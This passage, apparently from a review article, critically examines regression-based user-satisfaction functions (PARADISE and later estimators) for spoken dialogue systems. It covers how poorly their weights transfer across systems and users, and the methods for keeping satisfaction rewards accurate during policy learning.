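Manager score, human manager = −0.61 N(no-data replies) − 0.16 N(steering replies) + 0.21 N(task completion)

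Manager score, program = −0.35 N(checking ratio) + 0.35 N(κ) + 0.35 N(given-data ratio) − 0.17 N(abandoned ratio)

A no-data reply tells the user that the information is unavailable, and a steering reply points to something the system does have. The checking ratio is the share of system moves that ask the user to confirm something the system already assumes. The given-data ratio is the share of system moves that supply information, and the abandoned ratio is the share of requests that users gave up on. The two functions for the manager score have no predictors in common, and neither do the two for the full total.

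Some of this was unavoidable, because the human manager never asked a checking question. The checking ratio was therefore always zero in the first experiment and could not have had a weight. Some of it may be chance. Hajdinjak and Mihelič started with 25 candidate predictors and dropped those whose removal made little difference to the fit. Under their cut-off, a predictor with no relation to satisfaction would survive about one time in six, so three or four such predictors could easily remain.

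The weight on no-data replies changed too much for chance to explain. For the manager score, it was −0.61 in the first experiment, but in the second the predictor was not significant (p > 0.1). With about 60 users left after outliers were removed, this suggests a correlation weaker than about 0.2. Hajdinjak and Mihelič think the program steered users towards available data so well that missing data stopped bothering them. That is plausible, but no-data replies had also become rarer, and less variation makes an effect harder to detect in a regression.

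### A program built with the first function in hand

Hajdinjak and Mihelič (2007) add in *A Dialogue-management Evaluation Study* that the first experiment's results guided the program's design. The second experiment therefore shows, by accident, what happened after designers used a fitted function to decide what to improve.

| Average per dialogue | Human manager | Program |
|---|---|---|
| No-data replies | 1.67 | 0.94 |
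| Steering replies | 0.70 | 2.06 |
| Checking questions | 0 | 2.19 |
| Inappropriate replies | 0.41 | 0.90 |
| System response time (seconds) | 5.13 | 6.38 |
| Rated satisfaction (8 to 40) | 34.08 | 31.96 |

The first function put most of its weight on no-data replies, and the program cut them by 44%, but rated satisfaction fell by 2.1 points (p < 0.015). Hajdinjak and Mihelič expected a fall, because a person should manage a conversation better than their program. The system also answered more slowly, because the hidden person had to type out the meaning of what each user said. So the fall isn't evidence that reducing no-data replies was a mistake, and a program that ignored the function might have done worse.

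But the first function could hardly have predicted the fall, because it has no term for checking questions, inappropriate replies or slow responses, and all three increased. In the earlier invented examples, narrow prompts annoyed callers in ways the function did not measure. Here the new manager differed from the old one in several unmeasured ways.

### What z-scores hide

Applying the first function to the second experiment requires deciding how to compute the z-scores. If an evaluator uses the averages and standard deviations of the new dialogues, every predictor has an average of exactly zero, and so does predicted satisfaction. The human and the program would then get the same average score, as would any other system, however bad. Z-scores computed this way can show which dialogues within a set should rate higher, but not whether one set is better than another.

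The alternative is to keep the averages and standard deviations from the first experiment. Hajdinjak and Mihelič do not give the predictors' standard deviations, but we can estimate them roughly by assuming that the counts vary like independent random events, so that each standard deviation is the square root of the average. The drop in no-data replies then adds 0.39 to predicted satisfaction, and the extra steering replies subtract 0.26. The net gain of 0.13 standard deviations is about 0.7 points on the survey scale, but users' ratings fell by 2.1 points. The function would predict a fall only if the standard deviation of no-data replies in the first experiment had been at least 2.3 times that of steering replies. Under the assumption above, it was about 1.5 times.

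Hajdinjak and Mihelič recommend converting predictions back to the original rating scale, where the error is usually smaller relative to the rating. This requires the mean and standard deviation of the ratings, which are unknown for a new system until its users have filled in surveys. A borrowed function was supposed to make those surveys unnecessary.

Standardising also makes the published weights hard to compare. A standardised weight is the effect of one unit of the predictor, multiplied by the predictor's standard deviation and divided by that of the ratings. Suppose, on two systems, each extra 0.1 of recognition score raises satisfaction by 2 points, and the ratings have a standard deviation of 8. If recognition scores have a standard deviation of 0.20 on the first system and 0.05 on the second, their weights are:

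first system: 20 × 0.20 / 8 = 0.50

second system: 20 × 0.05 / 8 = 0.125

Callers care equally about being understood by both systems, but the weights differ by a factor of four. Some of the differences between published functions may be harmless in the same way, but reusing a weight on another system can give wrong estimates. A designer who applies the weight of 0.50 to new z-scores from the second system will calculate that a gain of 0.05 in recognition adds 4 points to satisfaction, when it adds 1.

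### Correlated predictors

When two predictors have correlation r, the standard error of each weight is 1/√(1 − r²) times what it would be if they were uncorrelated. At r = 0.7, the limit that Hajdinjak and Mihelič recommend, this factor is 1.4. At r = 0.91, the correlation between utterances and repairs in the 1997 demonstration, it is 2.4.

Removing one of two correlated predictors makes the weights steadier, but the weight of the remaining predictor then reflects the effects of both. This does no harm as long as the two stay correlated. In the weather experiments, elapsed time stayed correlated with the system's response time, at 0.7 in the first experiment and 0.8 in the second. The given-data ratio, however, correlated at −0.8 with the share of no-data replies in the first experiment and at −0.7 with the share of steering replies in the second. Replies that did not supply the requested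 data were mostly refusals under the human manager in the first experiment and mostly suggestions under the program in the second.

A borrowed function can become much less accurate when the correlations between measures change. Suppose satisfaction depends entirely on A, and B correlates with A at 0.8 in the log. If the evaluator keeps only B, its weight is 0.8 and the function explains 64% of the variance. Now suppose that callers want the same things from a new system, but the correlation between A and B is 0.2. The old weight produces errors with a variance of 1 + 0.8² − 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 1.32, while the satisfaction scores have a variance of 1, so the function is now worse than giving every caller the average rating.

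### The missing tenth

Another reason to doubt fitted functions is that researchers may leave out the observations that fit worst. Hajdinjak and Mihelič's functions fitted better after they removed about a tenth of the data as outliers, which they describe as a common practice. Some improvement would appear even if nothing were wrong with the data. If the errors are normally distributed and the evaluator discards the tenth of users with the largest errors, the variance of the errors falls by 38%, and the share of variance explained rises to the values in the last column.

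| Experiment and survey total | Reported before | Reported after | Expected from discarding the worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human manager, eight questions | 44% | 58% | 56% |
| Human manager, four questions | 39% | 59% | 51% |
| Program, eight questions | 18% | 26% | 26% |
| Program, four questions | 34% | 46% | 45% |

Three of the four gains are about the size that mechanical trimming would produce. Hajdinjak and Mihelič define outliers as observations at an abnormal distance from the others, so they may have used a different rule. But the higher figures are not a good guide to how well the functions would predict new users' satisfaction, because new users will include people like the tenth who were left out.

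When the function is used as a reward, leaving out these users may matter more than the inflated fit. Users with unusual ratings may well have had unusual conversations, such as a call that went badly wrong in a way the predictors missed. A learning system most needs to avoid such conversations, but the function was fitted without them.

### Five standard predictors in a smart home

In *Parameters for Quantifying the Interaction with Spoken Dialogue Telephone Services*, Möller tested the predictors on a very different system, INSPIRE, which controls lamps, blinds, a video recorder and an answering machine by voice. Twenty-four people each had three sessions with it, and a hidden transcriber stood in for the speech recogniser. After each session, they rated 37 statements. Möller extracted 64 measures from each session and used stepwise regression to select among them. He also fitted a function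 that had to use five measures similar to those in the 1997 paper. The table gives the adjusted share of variance explained.

| Rating to be predicted | Chosen from 64 measures, expert judges success | Chosen from 64 measures, user judges success | Five standard measures, expert judges success | Five standard measures, user judges success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall quality | 25% | 41% | 9% | 31% |
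| User satisfaction | 41% | 41% | 2% | 9% |
| Mean of all 37 ratings | 42% | 46% | 13% | 31% |

Möller refitted the weights each time, so the low figures for the five standard measures cannot come from using weights fitted to other data. Those measures capture little of what these people thought of INSPIRE. The larger set did much better, but with 64 candidate measures and only 72 sessions, some of its success is probably due to picking measures that happened to fit those sessions.

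It also made a big difference who judged whether the user had succeeded. The five standard measures explained 31% of the variance in overall quality when users judged their own success, but only 9% when an expert judged it from the transcripts. The correlation between the two judgements was very low. The AT&T studies often used the caller's own report, as the ELVIS functions do. A user's report of success is partly an opinion about the session, which would help it to predict other opinions in the same questionnaire. A designer who uses a function that relies on this report also still has to survey users.

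Recognition remained important, which supports the AT&T results. Measures of speech recognition and understanding had some of the strongest correlations with the ratings, even though the simulated recogniser got 97.2% of words right. Hajdinjak and Mihelič had expected recognition to matter less once errors became rare. However, the correlations with overall quality did not exceed 0.42, and users' impressions of how well INSPIRE understood them correlated at only 0.41 with its measured understanding.

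*Towards generic quality prediction models for spoken dialogue systems* (Möller, 2005) found in two experiments that changing the user group and changing the system's configuration both significantly affected how well the models predicted. The configuration finding matters most for a learning system, whose behaviour changes throughout training.

### Nine travel systems

The DARPA Communicator programme supplied the data for Henderson and colleagues' policy. Walker, Rudnicky and colleagues (2002), in *DARPA Communicator Evaluation*, describe 1,904 dialogues with nine travel-planning systems in 2000 and 2001. All nine had the same kind of task, so a satisfaction function fitted to some of them should be more likely to work for the others than one fitted to dialogues about email and applied to dialogues about lamps.

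According to the notes by Bruninghaus and colleagues, a function fitted to the 2000 data explained 35% of the variance in satisfaction, and adding counts of different kinds of utterance raised the variance explained by a similar function from 37% to 42%. These functions were fitted to the pooled dialogues, so the figures do not show whether a function fitted to eight of the systems would predict ratings of the ninth. Bruninghaus and colleagues also warn that stepwise regression is sensitive to the order in which predictors enter and the criterion for letting them in, so two analysts with the same data could end up with different predictors.

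Sanders and colleagues found that recognition errors correlated less closely with satisfaction in 2001 than in 2000, as the systems had become better at working around errors. This suggests that weights can become outdated within a year, even in one programme with one kind of task. A system that learns to recover from misunderstandings during training could cause the same change, making the weight on recognition in its own reward too high.

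### Predicting a caller and predicting an average

Engelbrecht and Möller (2007), in *Pragmatic Usage of Linear Regression Models for the Prediction of User Judgments*, tested how well such functions predict the ratings of people whose data was not used in the fitting. Walker's cross-validation for ELVIS had held out individual calls, not all the calls from a given caller. Engelbrecht and Möller used an INSPIRE experiment with 28 people and 84 dialogues, and an experiment with BoRIS, a telephone restaurant guide for the German city of Bochum, in which 40 people made 197 calls. The functions predicted a single rating of overall quality. Functions fitted to all the data explained 58% of the variance for INSPIRE and 47% for BoRIS. When each person's ratings were predicted from a function fitted to everyone else's data, the functions explained 20% and 24%.

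The systems, tasks and questionnaires stayed the same, so the drop comes only from moving to new people. Part of it is probably overfitting, because Engelbrecht and Möller had very many measures and few dialogues, whereas Walker's ELVIS function had four predictors and about 200 calls. The rest presumably reflects real differences in how people rate.

Engelbrecht and Möller argue that the low figures matter less than they seem to, because designers want to know the average rating of a version of the system, not the rating of one caller. Their functions predicted these averages much better. Both experiments simulated different levels of recognition accuracy, and the predicted averages showed the same pattern as the real ones, with ratings dropping quickly once word accuracy fell below 73% for INSPIRE and 80% for BoRIS. The functions also reproduced the large drop in ratings when BoRIS had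 a synthetic voice, but missed the smaller difference between a male and a female speaker.

Average satisfaction is easier to predict than a single user's rating because individual differences cancel out. Suppose a function explains 20% of the variance in ratings and the other 80% is personal taste. Averaged over 50 independent calls, taste leaves an error of √(0.8/50), or about 0.13 standard deviations. But if part of the unexplained variance comes from something that affects all the callers to one version, such as an irritating prompt, more calls will not reduce the error it adds to a comparison of versions.

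BoRIS confirmed what callers said either by asking an explicit question or by mentioning it in its next prompt. Callers showed no significant preference between the two (F = 0.02, p = 0.89). The fitted functions predicted a larger difference (F = 2.88, p = 0.09, or F = 3.10, p = 0.08 for unseen users). Engelbrecht and Möller conclude that the predictions and the ratings lead to the same result, because neither difference is significant. That is right for an evaluator who applies a significance test, but a learning algorithm rewarded with predicted satisfaction would settle on whichever strategy scored higher, without testing whether the difference was significant.

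The dialogue logs describe durations, errors and the suitability of replies, but not how a voice sounds. The function fitted to them presumably detected the synthetic voice through a side effect, such as longer or shorter prompts. That works for the versions in the experiment, but if the side effect was prompt length, a designer who changed the length of the prompts would change the predicted rating without changing the voice.

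Weights can also differ between systems because better recognition made little difference to ratings above 73% or 80% accuracy. A straight line fitted to a system with poor recognition will therefore be steeper than one fitted to a system with good recognition, even if callers to both react in the same way. Weights borrowed from an old system with a poor recogniser will tend to overstate how much a modern system gains from further improvements in recognition.

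### Training on one corpus and testing on three

*Improving Cross Database Prediction of Dialogue Quality Using Mixture of Experts* (Engelbrecht, Ketabdar and Möller, 2010) contrasts two earlier results on prediction across systems. In the AT&T result, functions lost little accuracy on other data, but in a 2008 study by Möller, Engelbrecht and Schleicher, accuracy fell drastically. Engelbrecht, Ketabdar and Möller ran their own test on three sets of dialogues: 45 calls to three commercial public-transport systems, 200 calls to BoRIS and 196 dialogues with INSPIRE.

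They reduced the ratings to three levels: worse than fair, fair and better than fair. They also replaced linear regression with two probabilistic classifiers, a naive Bayes classifier that uses summary measures of each dialogue, such as the number of misunderstood utterances, and a Markov chain that uses the order of events. Each model predicted ratings from all three sets, always for users whose dialogues were not in its training data. The average error is in steps on the three-level scale.

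| Training data | Naive Bayes, correlation | Naive Bayes, average error | Markov chain, correlation | Markov chain, average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public transport | −0.24 | 1.11 | 0.32 | 0.70 |
| BoRIS | 0.38 | 0.65 | 0.23 | 0.76 |
| INSPIRE | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| All three | 0.42 | 0.70 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| Combination of all four models | 0.45 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.61 |

Always guessing "fair", the middle of the three levels, would give an average error of 0.73, because 27% of ratings are "fair" and the other 73% are one step away. Several of the models do no better than this or barely better, and the naive Bayes model trained on public-transport calls does far worse. Its predictions correlate negatively with the ratings, so it tended to give higher predictions to dialogues that people rated lower. Training a policy to maximise those predictions across the three kinds of system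 would, on average, push it towards lower ratings.

The public-transport set had only 15 callers, which probably explains part of the failure. The good result for INSPIRE is also weaker evidence than it appears, because 44% of all the dialogues in the study came from that system. Even the models trained on all three sets had an advantage that they would not have with a new system. The measures include the share of recorded rather than synthetic speech and the average length of prompts, which could indicate which system a dialogue came from. A model could then predict that system's typical rating without capturing anything about what makes a dialogue good.

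The combined model uses whichever of the four models agree with each other. For naive Bayes, its average error was significantly smaller than that of one model trained on all the data (0.61 against 0.70 in the table), but for the Markov chain there was no gain (0.61 against 0.60). Its main advantage was that it never did badly. Engelbrecht and colleagues found it encouraging that adding a little data from other systems helped, and suggest that a few more data sets might solve the problem. They also say that the accuracy was still too low for practical use, and their introduction lists rewards for learned dialogue managers among the possible uses.

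The weights may transfer poorly partly because what people notice depends on what goes wrong. The 2010 paper by Engelbrecht and colleagues cites their earlier *Weighting the Coefficients in PARADISE Models to Increase Their Generalizability* (Engelbrecht, Kühnel and Möller, 2008) as showing that users' attention to other aspects of a system shifts with the number of understanding errors. If so, no fixed set of weights can be right for both a system that misunderstands a lot and one that rarely does. A policy that improves understanding would move users from the first kind of system towards the second.

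### Twenty-five people, one conversation

Different users may also want different things from the same system, but their ratings are usually hard to compare because every caller has a different conversation. *A Closer Look at Quality Judgments of Spoken Dialog Systems* (Engelbrecht, Hartard and colleagues, 2009) avoided this problem by scripting the conversations. Twenty-five people each went through the same five dialogues with a version of BoRIS, in which a hidden person played the prompts and introduced misunderstandings at fixed points. After every turn, the participants pressed a key to rate the dialogue so far, from bad to excellent.

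Listeners to the same dialogue rated its opening turn anywhere from 3 to 5, and their ratings spread further when the system made errors. Most people lowered their rating after an error, but some raised it, explaining in later interviews that they liked how the system responded with help and a rephrased question. Any score computed from the log is the same for every listener to a dialogue, so these differences limit how well it can predict individual ratings.

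Some of the disagreement arose because people used the scale differently. Task success, the strongest single predictor, explained 15% of the variance in raw ratings and 24% after Engelbrecht and colleagues rescaled each person's ratings to the same mean and standard deviation. Some of the disagreement was also related to user traits. People with more affinity for technology penalised understanding errors less and were more positive about confirmations and repetitions. A model with the current error, the type of utterance, two user traits and the two previous ratings explained 76% of the variance. But this model needs ratings the person has just given, so it can't replace asking for them.

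Engelbrecht and colleagues also report from earlier work that largely the same factors predicted ratings for different users of one system, but users differed in how strongly each factor was related to their ratings. An evaluator could therefore be right that errors matter to everybody and still give errors the wrong weight for most of the people who will use the system.

A wrong weight can change what a system learns to do. Suppose one misunderstanding lowers satisfaction by 0.2 points for people who are comfortable with technology and by 0.6 points for everyone else. If half of the callers in the log belong to each group, the fitted weight will be 0.4. Suppose also that a confirmation question lowers satisfaction by 0.1 points and prevents a misunderstanding one time in five. At a weight of 0.4, preventing those misunderstandings saves an average of only 0.08 points per question, so the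 system learns not to ask. If 80% of the public belong to the less comfortable group, the correct weight is 0.52, the average saving is 0.104 points, and the system should ask. These numbers are invented, but callers from a campus or a company's own staff could easily differ from the public in this way.

Recruited test users also differ from real callers in that researchers tell them what to ask for. Möller points out that judging task success requires knowing the user's exact aims, which is possible in a laboratory but generally not in the field. A function that uses task success as a predictor may therefore need a substitute for it on real calls, such as assuming that a caller who hung up after hearing a timetable got the right one. The weights would then be applied to a measure that the researchers never tested.

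The weights may also not hold as users gain experience with a system. Walker warned that regular users of email by phone might come to prefer strategies that novices dislike, and NJFun's learned policy seemed to help callers only after their first two tasks. The 25 listeners had little chance to get used to BoRIS, since each heard only five scripted dialogues and a practice one.

### When a long conversation is a good one

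The weight on dialogue length is the hardest to carry over. PARADISE treats length as a cost, but the functions fitted to telephone systems differ in how much weight they give it and in how it is measured.

| Function for the full satisfaction score | Measure of length | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Voice email, early trial | Caller's turns | −0.32 |
| ELVIS, 108 calls | Elapsed time | −0.15 |
| ELVIS, 232 calls | Elapsed time | −0.34 |
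| ELVIS, 232 calls | System turns | +0.26 |
| ELVIS, 219 calls | None | – |
| Weather service, human manager | None | – |
| Weather service, program | Time per request | −0.23 |

The one positive weight on dialogue length comes from a function that also penalises elapsed time. In the other functions, length counts against the system or drops out. It may drop out because, in Möller's INSPIRE results, how long a dialogue felt to users had very little relation to how long it lasted.

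All of these systems were built for specific tasks, and a caller who wants a train time gains nothing from a longer call. But people who are enjoying a casual conversation tend to continue it. Walker, Harmon and colleagues (2021) developed a PARADISE-style model for systems in the Alexa Prize, a competition for programs that chat with people on open topics. They note that recent work on such systems uses dialogue length, alongside human ratings, as a measure of quality. This reverses the original method, which treated length as something to keep down.

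A function fitted to the 232 ELVIS calls would therefore push a chat system in the wrong direction. Its weight of −0.34 would lower predicted satisfaction by about a third of a standard deviation for each standard deviation of added length, so a learning system would gain by ending conversations early. Rewarding length would be unreliable too, because a conversation can also be long when the system keeps misunderstanding and the person keeps trying, and a count of turns cannot distinguish this from enjoyment.

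### One estimator for many domains

More recent models use much more of the dialogue instead of relying on a handful of predictors. Amazon's *IQ-Net* is a neural network that estimates the quality of an interaction directly from the text of the dialogue and data about the system, without features designed by hand. Its developers present it as a generic model for many domains and systems. Nobody has to decide in advance whether no-data replies or checking questions will matter, which removes one obstacle to transfer. But the network still learns from ratings of existing systems. A test of whether it is generic would have to use a domain missing from the training data, because a network trained on every domain can learn the usual rating in each.

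Even simple properties of dialogues vary a great deal between domains. *Predicting Interaction Quality in Customer Service Dialogs* (2017) uses two sets from a public corpus called LEGO and two private sets of customer-service conversations. The LEGO dialogues average 25 to 27 turns and a quality score of 3.5 to 3.9, while the customer-service dialogues average about 7 turns and a score of 4.3 to 4.4. A seven-turn dialogue is normal in customer service, but in LEGO it is unusually short and may well be one that the caller gave up on, so an estimator trained on LEGO could misjudge it. An estimator trained on customer service would have the reverse problem with LEGO, where the dialogues are almost four times as long.

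## How can a satisfaction reward be kept accurate during training?

A satisfaction estimator trained on one kind of dialogue can misjudge another, and a dialogue system keeps producing new kinds as it learns. Designers can refit the reward on ratings from the new policy's users, estimate quality turn by turn, ask for ratings while the system learns, compare strategies using only user ratings, or keep the policy close to the logged behaviour. These methods fix different problems, and some need far more ratings than others.

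### Refitting the reward on the new policy's users

Rieser and Lemon (2011), in *Learning and Evaluation of Dialogue Strategies for New Applications*, went through nearly the whole cycle with a music player for cars, work partly published in 2008. No working system existed, so they began with a Wizard-of-Oz experiment in which six people took turns playing the system for 21 users, who asked for songs in German while steering a driving simulator. The wizards read transcripts of the requests, and software deleted words at random from 40% of them to imitate recognition errors. A wizard could read out the search results or show them as a list on the screen. The policy had to learn when to stop asking questions and present the results, and whether to present them by voice or on the screen.

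Rieser and Lemon did not add up the whole questionnaire. Their target was task ease, the average of two answers: whether the task was easy to solve and whether the user had no problems finding the information. A PARADISE-style regression gave this reward:

Task ease = −20.2 × dialogue length + 11.8 × task completion + 8.7 × multimodal score

The multimodal score is the average of four other answers, all about how the system presented its results. The equation explained 14% of the variance, or 12% when adjusted for the number of predictors. Simulated users don't fill in questionnaires, so for training Rieser and Lemon replaced the multimodal score with curves that estimate it from the number of songs presented. The curve for lists on the screen is quadratic and peaks at about 15 songs. For speech, the estimate is a straight line that turns negative at four songs.

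The quadratic's values far from its peak are pure extrapolation. In one simulated dialogue it gave a list of 238 songs a value of −2,151, although the answers it was fitted to ranged from 1 to 5. The error was harmless because it penalized a long list, which nobody wants while driving. But it makes the reward totals nearly meaningless. In simulation the learned policy averaged 44 points and the comparison policy −1,741, a gap that mostly reflects the shape of the quadratic.

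The learned policy was trained on about 20,000 dialogues with a simulated user built from the wizard data. The comparison policy imitated the average wizard. It presented its results 48% of the time, reading the songs aloud if there were fewer than four and otherwise showing them all on the screen. Seventeen people then did 12 tasks each, using both policies, for a total of 204 dialogues. They typed their requests so that recognition errors would not affect the ratings, which now ran from 1 to 7.

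| Average | Imitated wizard | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|
| Task ease | 4.78 | 5.51 |
| Timing of the results | 4.42 | 5.36 |
| Presentation on screen | 4.57 | 5.32 |
| Presentation by speech | 4.94 | 5.55 |
| Would use it in future | 3.86 | 4.68 |
| Turns per dialogue | 5.9 | 5.1 |
| Songs listed on screen | 52 | 9 |

All the differences in ratings are significant (p < .001). NJFun and TownInfo had improved task completion without a visible change in ratings, but here a policy trained on a fitted reward clearly pleased people more. The article's conclusion has a 49% rise in task ease, but the rise calculated from the averages is 15%. The comparison policy was also easy to beat because it had no upper limit on the length of its lists. A hand-written rule capping them at 15 songs might have removed much of the difference in ratings.

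Rieser and Lemon then refitted the equation to the trial ratings, separately for each policy. It explained 48% of the variance in ratings for the learned policy and 55% for the policy that imitated the wizard, and the two new equations were almost identical. Task completion dropped out of the equation because almost everyone completed the task. Presentation had about three times as much weight relative to dialogue length as it had in the Wizard-of-Oz equation, so a policy retrained on the new weights would spend more turns on getting a good list. Rieser and Lemon left that retraining for later work.

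They also tested whether an equation fitted to one policy's ratings could predict the other's.

| Fitted to ratings of | Predicting ratings of | Typical error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Wizard-of-Oz sessions | Wizard-of-Oz sessions | 0.82 (5-point scale) |
| Imitated wizard | Imitated wizard | 1.27 |
| Learned policy | Learned policy | 1.06 |
| Learned policy | Imitated wizard | 1.23 |
| Imitated wizard | Learned policy | 1.03 |

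Each equation predicted the other policy's ratings as well as that policy's own equation did. This is close to the test that Prentice's fourth condition calls for, and a reward that passes it should stay accurate when the policy changes. But the same 17 people rated both policies. The equations also still include the multimodal score, which users give on the same form as the rating being predicted, so some of the agreement between predicted and actual ratings is between two answers from the same user.

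The table lacks the most important comparison, because nobody tested how well the Wizard-of-Oz equation used to train the policy predicted the ratings of that policy's users. Rieser and Lemon call the equation a valid first estimate, partly because its error on the Wizard-of-Oz data was small. But with so little variance explained, an error of 0.82 implies that the ratings had a standard deviation of only about 0.9, so guessing the average every time would have done nearly as well. The equation's predictions were also worst for short dialogues. Most of the Wizard-of-Oz dialogues lasted more than 14 turns and the learned policy's averaged five, so training moved the system toward the dialogues where the reward was least reliable, although the two counts may not define a turn in the same way.

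The published weights also have a problem with units. A regression equation with a constant must return the average rating when given the average predictors. For the learned policy, the published equation returns about 4.6, but its users gave an average rating of 5.5. The weights are probably standardised, but the constant is not. If the training reward mixed units in the same way, its penalty of 20.2 points per turn does not reflect how much users minded an extra turn.

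Refitting the satisfaction model corrects weights that have gone out of date because the policy now produces dialogues unlike those in the logs. It does not remove confounding, since the new weights come from the same kind of regression. It also requires a new group of users after every round of training.

### Estimating quality turn by turn

Interaction Quality, a measure developed for telephone systems, replaces PARADISE's single weighted sum for the whole dialogue with a score for each turn. Experts score each turn of logged dialogues from 1 (completely unsatisfied) to 5 (satisfied). A classifier learns to predict these scores from measures the system logs automatically for the current turn, the last few turns and the dialogue so far. It can therefore score three misunderstandings in a row differently from three spread over a long call, and it needs neither a questionnaire nor knowledge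 of what the caller wanted.

Ultes, Miehle and Minker, in *On the Applicability of a User Satisfaction-based Reward for Dialogue Policy Learning*, used the estimate of user satisfaction as a reward for a system that gives bus information. One reward gave 20 points for a successful task, and the other gave 20 points if the estimated quality at the end was 4 or more. Both subtracted one point per turn. The researchers stated in advance that they expected a policy trained on satisfaction to succeed about as often as one trained on success, because users whose task fails are presumably not satisfied. They also expected the policy trained on success to give lower satisfaction.

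Each policy trained on 1,000 dialogues with a simulated caller, and the training was repeated five times. The figures are averages over the last 200 dialogues, with confidence intervals.

| | Trained on estimated quality | Trained on task success |
|---|---|---|
| Task success | 56.3% (±11.8) | 45.4% (±9.5) |
| Final estimated quality (1 to 5) | 2.0 (±0.5) | 1.5 (±0.5) |
| Turns | 13.3 | 14.2 |

Ultes and colleagues consider both expectations clearly met. They treat the 11-point gap in success as insignificant and the half-point gap in quality as real. But the two gaps are equally large relative to their intervals, so the experiment shows a difference either in both measures or in neither.

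The second expectation was also nearly certain to hold, because the classifier that supplied the reward also supplied the quality figure. A policy trained on any score, even a bad one, will usually do better on it than a policy trained on something else. The result on task success is more informative because the reward did not include task success. It suggests that maximising estimated quality did not reduce task completion, at least with these simulated callers. Ultes and colleagues acknowledge that testing the effect on satisfaction requires an experiment with real users.

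The averages also cast doubt on the assumption behind the first expectation. If the average final quality is 2.0 on a scale that starts at 1, at most a third of the dialogues can have reached 4. But 56% succeeded, so at least two in five of the successful dialogues fell short of 4 and earned no final reward. Either successful calls often left the simulated caller in a poor state, or the classifier's ratings were too low. In cross-validation, its average accuracy over the five levels was 55%, compared with 69% for human raters.

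Later work has changed the estimator more than the way it is tested. *Improving Interaction Quality Estimation with BiLSTMs* (2020) trains a neural network on the bus dialogues, uses it to supply the reward in five other domains, and reports that the resulting policies do well on both success and satisfaction. This is a harder test than training and using an estimator in the same domain. In *Is the User Enjoying the Conversation?*, Rojas-Barahona (2021) used a hierarchical network that reads the text of the conversation, and found that task success improved greatly when the network's estimates supplied the reward. Higher success shows that such a reward is usable, but it doesn't show that users were more satisfied.

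A better estimator reduces errors caused by an oversimplified equation. But it learns from logged dialogues, so confounding in those dialogues can bias it, and the logs contain no examples of conversations that only the new policy produces.

### Asking for ratings when the estimate is uncertain

A system can collect ratings of its new conversations while it learns. Asking every user for a rating is expensive, and real users often won't stay on the line to give one. So Su, Gašić and colleagues (2016), in *On-line Active Reward Learning for Policy Optimisation in Spoken Dialogue Systems*, trained the reward model and the policy together and asked users for ratings only when the reward model's prediction was uncertain.

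One system gave information by telephone about some 150 restaurants in Cambridge, and paid users called it. After each call, a neural network condensed the dialogue into 64 numbers. From these, a Gaussian process, a statistical method that predicts from similar past cases and estimates its own uncertainty, estimated the probability that the call had succeeded. After an initial period in which it asked more often, the system asked the user "Did you find all the information you were looking for?" only if that probability lay between 15% and 85%. Outside that range it used the model's prediction. The reward was 20 points for success minus one point per turn. Because the question was about finding information, the model learned success as users saw it, which is narrower than satisfaction.

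Su and colleagues compared this source of reward with three others, training three policies with each. The first used every user's answer as given. The second used only calls in which the user's answer agreed with an objective check of the assigned task, which meant collecting about 700 calls to get 500 usable ones. The third used a success estimator trained on simulated dialogues and needed no answers from users.

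| Source of the reward | Success according to users, calls 400–500 | Calls 500–850 |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that agree with the objective check | 85.0% | – |
| Estimator trained on simulations | 89.0% | – |
| Every user's answer | 90.7% | 87.1% |
| Model that asks when unsure | 91.7% | 90.9% |

Over the later calls, the model that asked users for feedback selectively did significantly better than the one that used every answer. Su and colleagues think this is because the selective model allows for mistaken answers. Users sometimes forgot part of the task and reported success without having asked for the address they were supposed to get. The three selective models also asked for feedback much less often, making 454 requests over 2,550 calls, or 18%.

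The remaining 2,096 calls show the weakness of requesting feedback only when the model is uncertain. Users considered 204 of them failures, and the model correctly classified just 52% of those. It therefore gave the full success reward to about 98 failed calls, roughly one in 20 of all the calls it scored as successes. Its uncertainty was low for all 98, so more training under the same rule would not necessarily have triggered requests for feedback on such calls. Su and colleagues could count these errors because their paid users had rated the calls anyway. A deployed system would have no such record, and its policy could drift towards the kinds of failure that the model scores as success. Requesting feedback on a random 5% of the low-uncertainty calls as well would have added about 105 requests and found about five of the 98 errors, enough to reveal the problem but not to measure it precisely.

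Ratings collected in this way keep the reward up to date for the kinds of dialogue the policy now produces, which the Wizard-of-Oz equation could not do. They don't broaden what the reward measures, and Su and colleagues say that a focus on task success may be too simple for many commercial uses.

### Comparing ratings without predictors

A designer can avoid confounded predictors by leaving them out, assigning strategies at random and comparing average ratings. ELVIS's training calls made this comparison possible for the choice of initiative. Among the studies here, Rieser and Lemon's trial comes closest to this method, since every user tried both policies. Having each user try both also keeps differences in how generously people rate from affecting the comparison.

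Adding recognition scores to the regression to make such a comparison more precise can reverse its result. In the earlier invented example, a regression on the randomly chosen strategy alone gives the correct effect of 0.2 for narrow prompts that annoy nobody. Controlling for recognition changes the estimate to −0.5, the rating gap between callers with equal recognition scores under the two kinds of prompt. Facts settled before the call, such as whether the caller has used the system before, are safe to include.

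Such a trial needs many ratings. Suppose single ratings have a standard deviation of 1.2 on a five-point scale, and the better option in a choice that comes up once in every call raises satisfaction by 0.2 points. The trial then needs about 1,130 rated calls from different people for an 80% chance of detecting the effect. If the choice comes up in only one call in ten, it needs about 11,300. Flipping a separate coin for each choice lets the same calls test all the choices at once, as long as the effect of one doesn't depend on another. Under the same assumptions, NJFun's 311 training calls could have reliably revealed only effects of about 0.4 points or more, even for choices made in every call.

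A system can also learn directly from users' ratings, as one policy in Su and colleagues' study did by taking every user's answer as its reward. This leaves no estimator to exploit, but the ratings can still mislead if unhappy users answer less often. Suppose half of callers would give a 4 and half would give a 2. If 40% of the first group and 20% of the second answer the survey, the average rating is 3.3, although the true average is 3. A strategy that drives unhappy callers away before the survey would therefore look better than it is.

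Randomly assigning dialogue strategies shows how each one affects satisfaction, whatever the hidden causes of satisfaction are. It gives no information about strategies the system has never tried.

### Staying close to the logged behaviour

Laidlaw and colleagues' bound says that a proxy reward can be trusted only as far as the new policy resembles the logged one. They turn this into a training objective:

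maximise: proxy reward − λ × √χ², where λ = σ × √(1 − r²)

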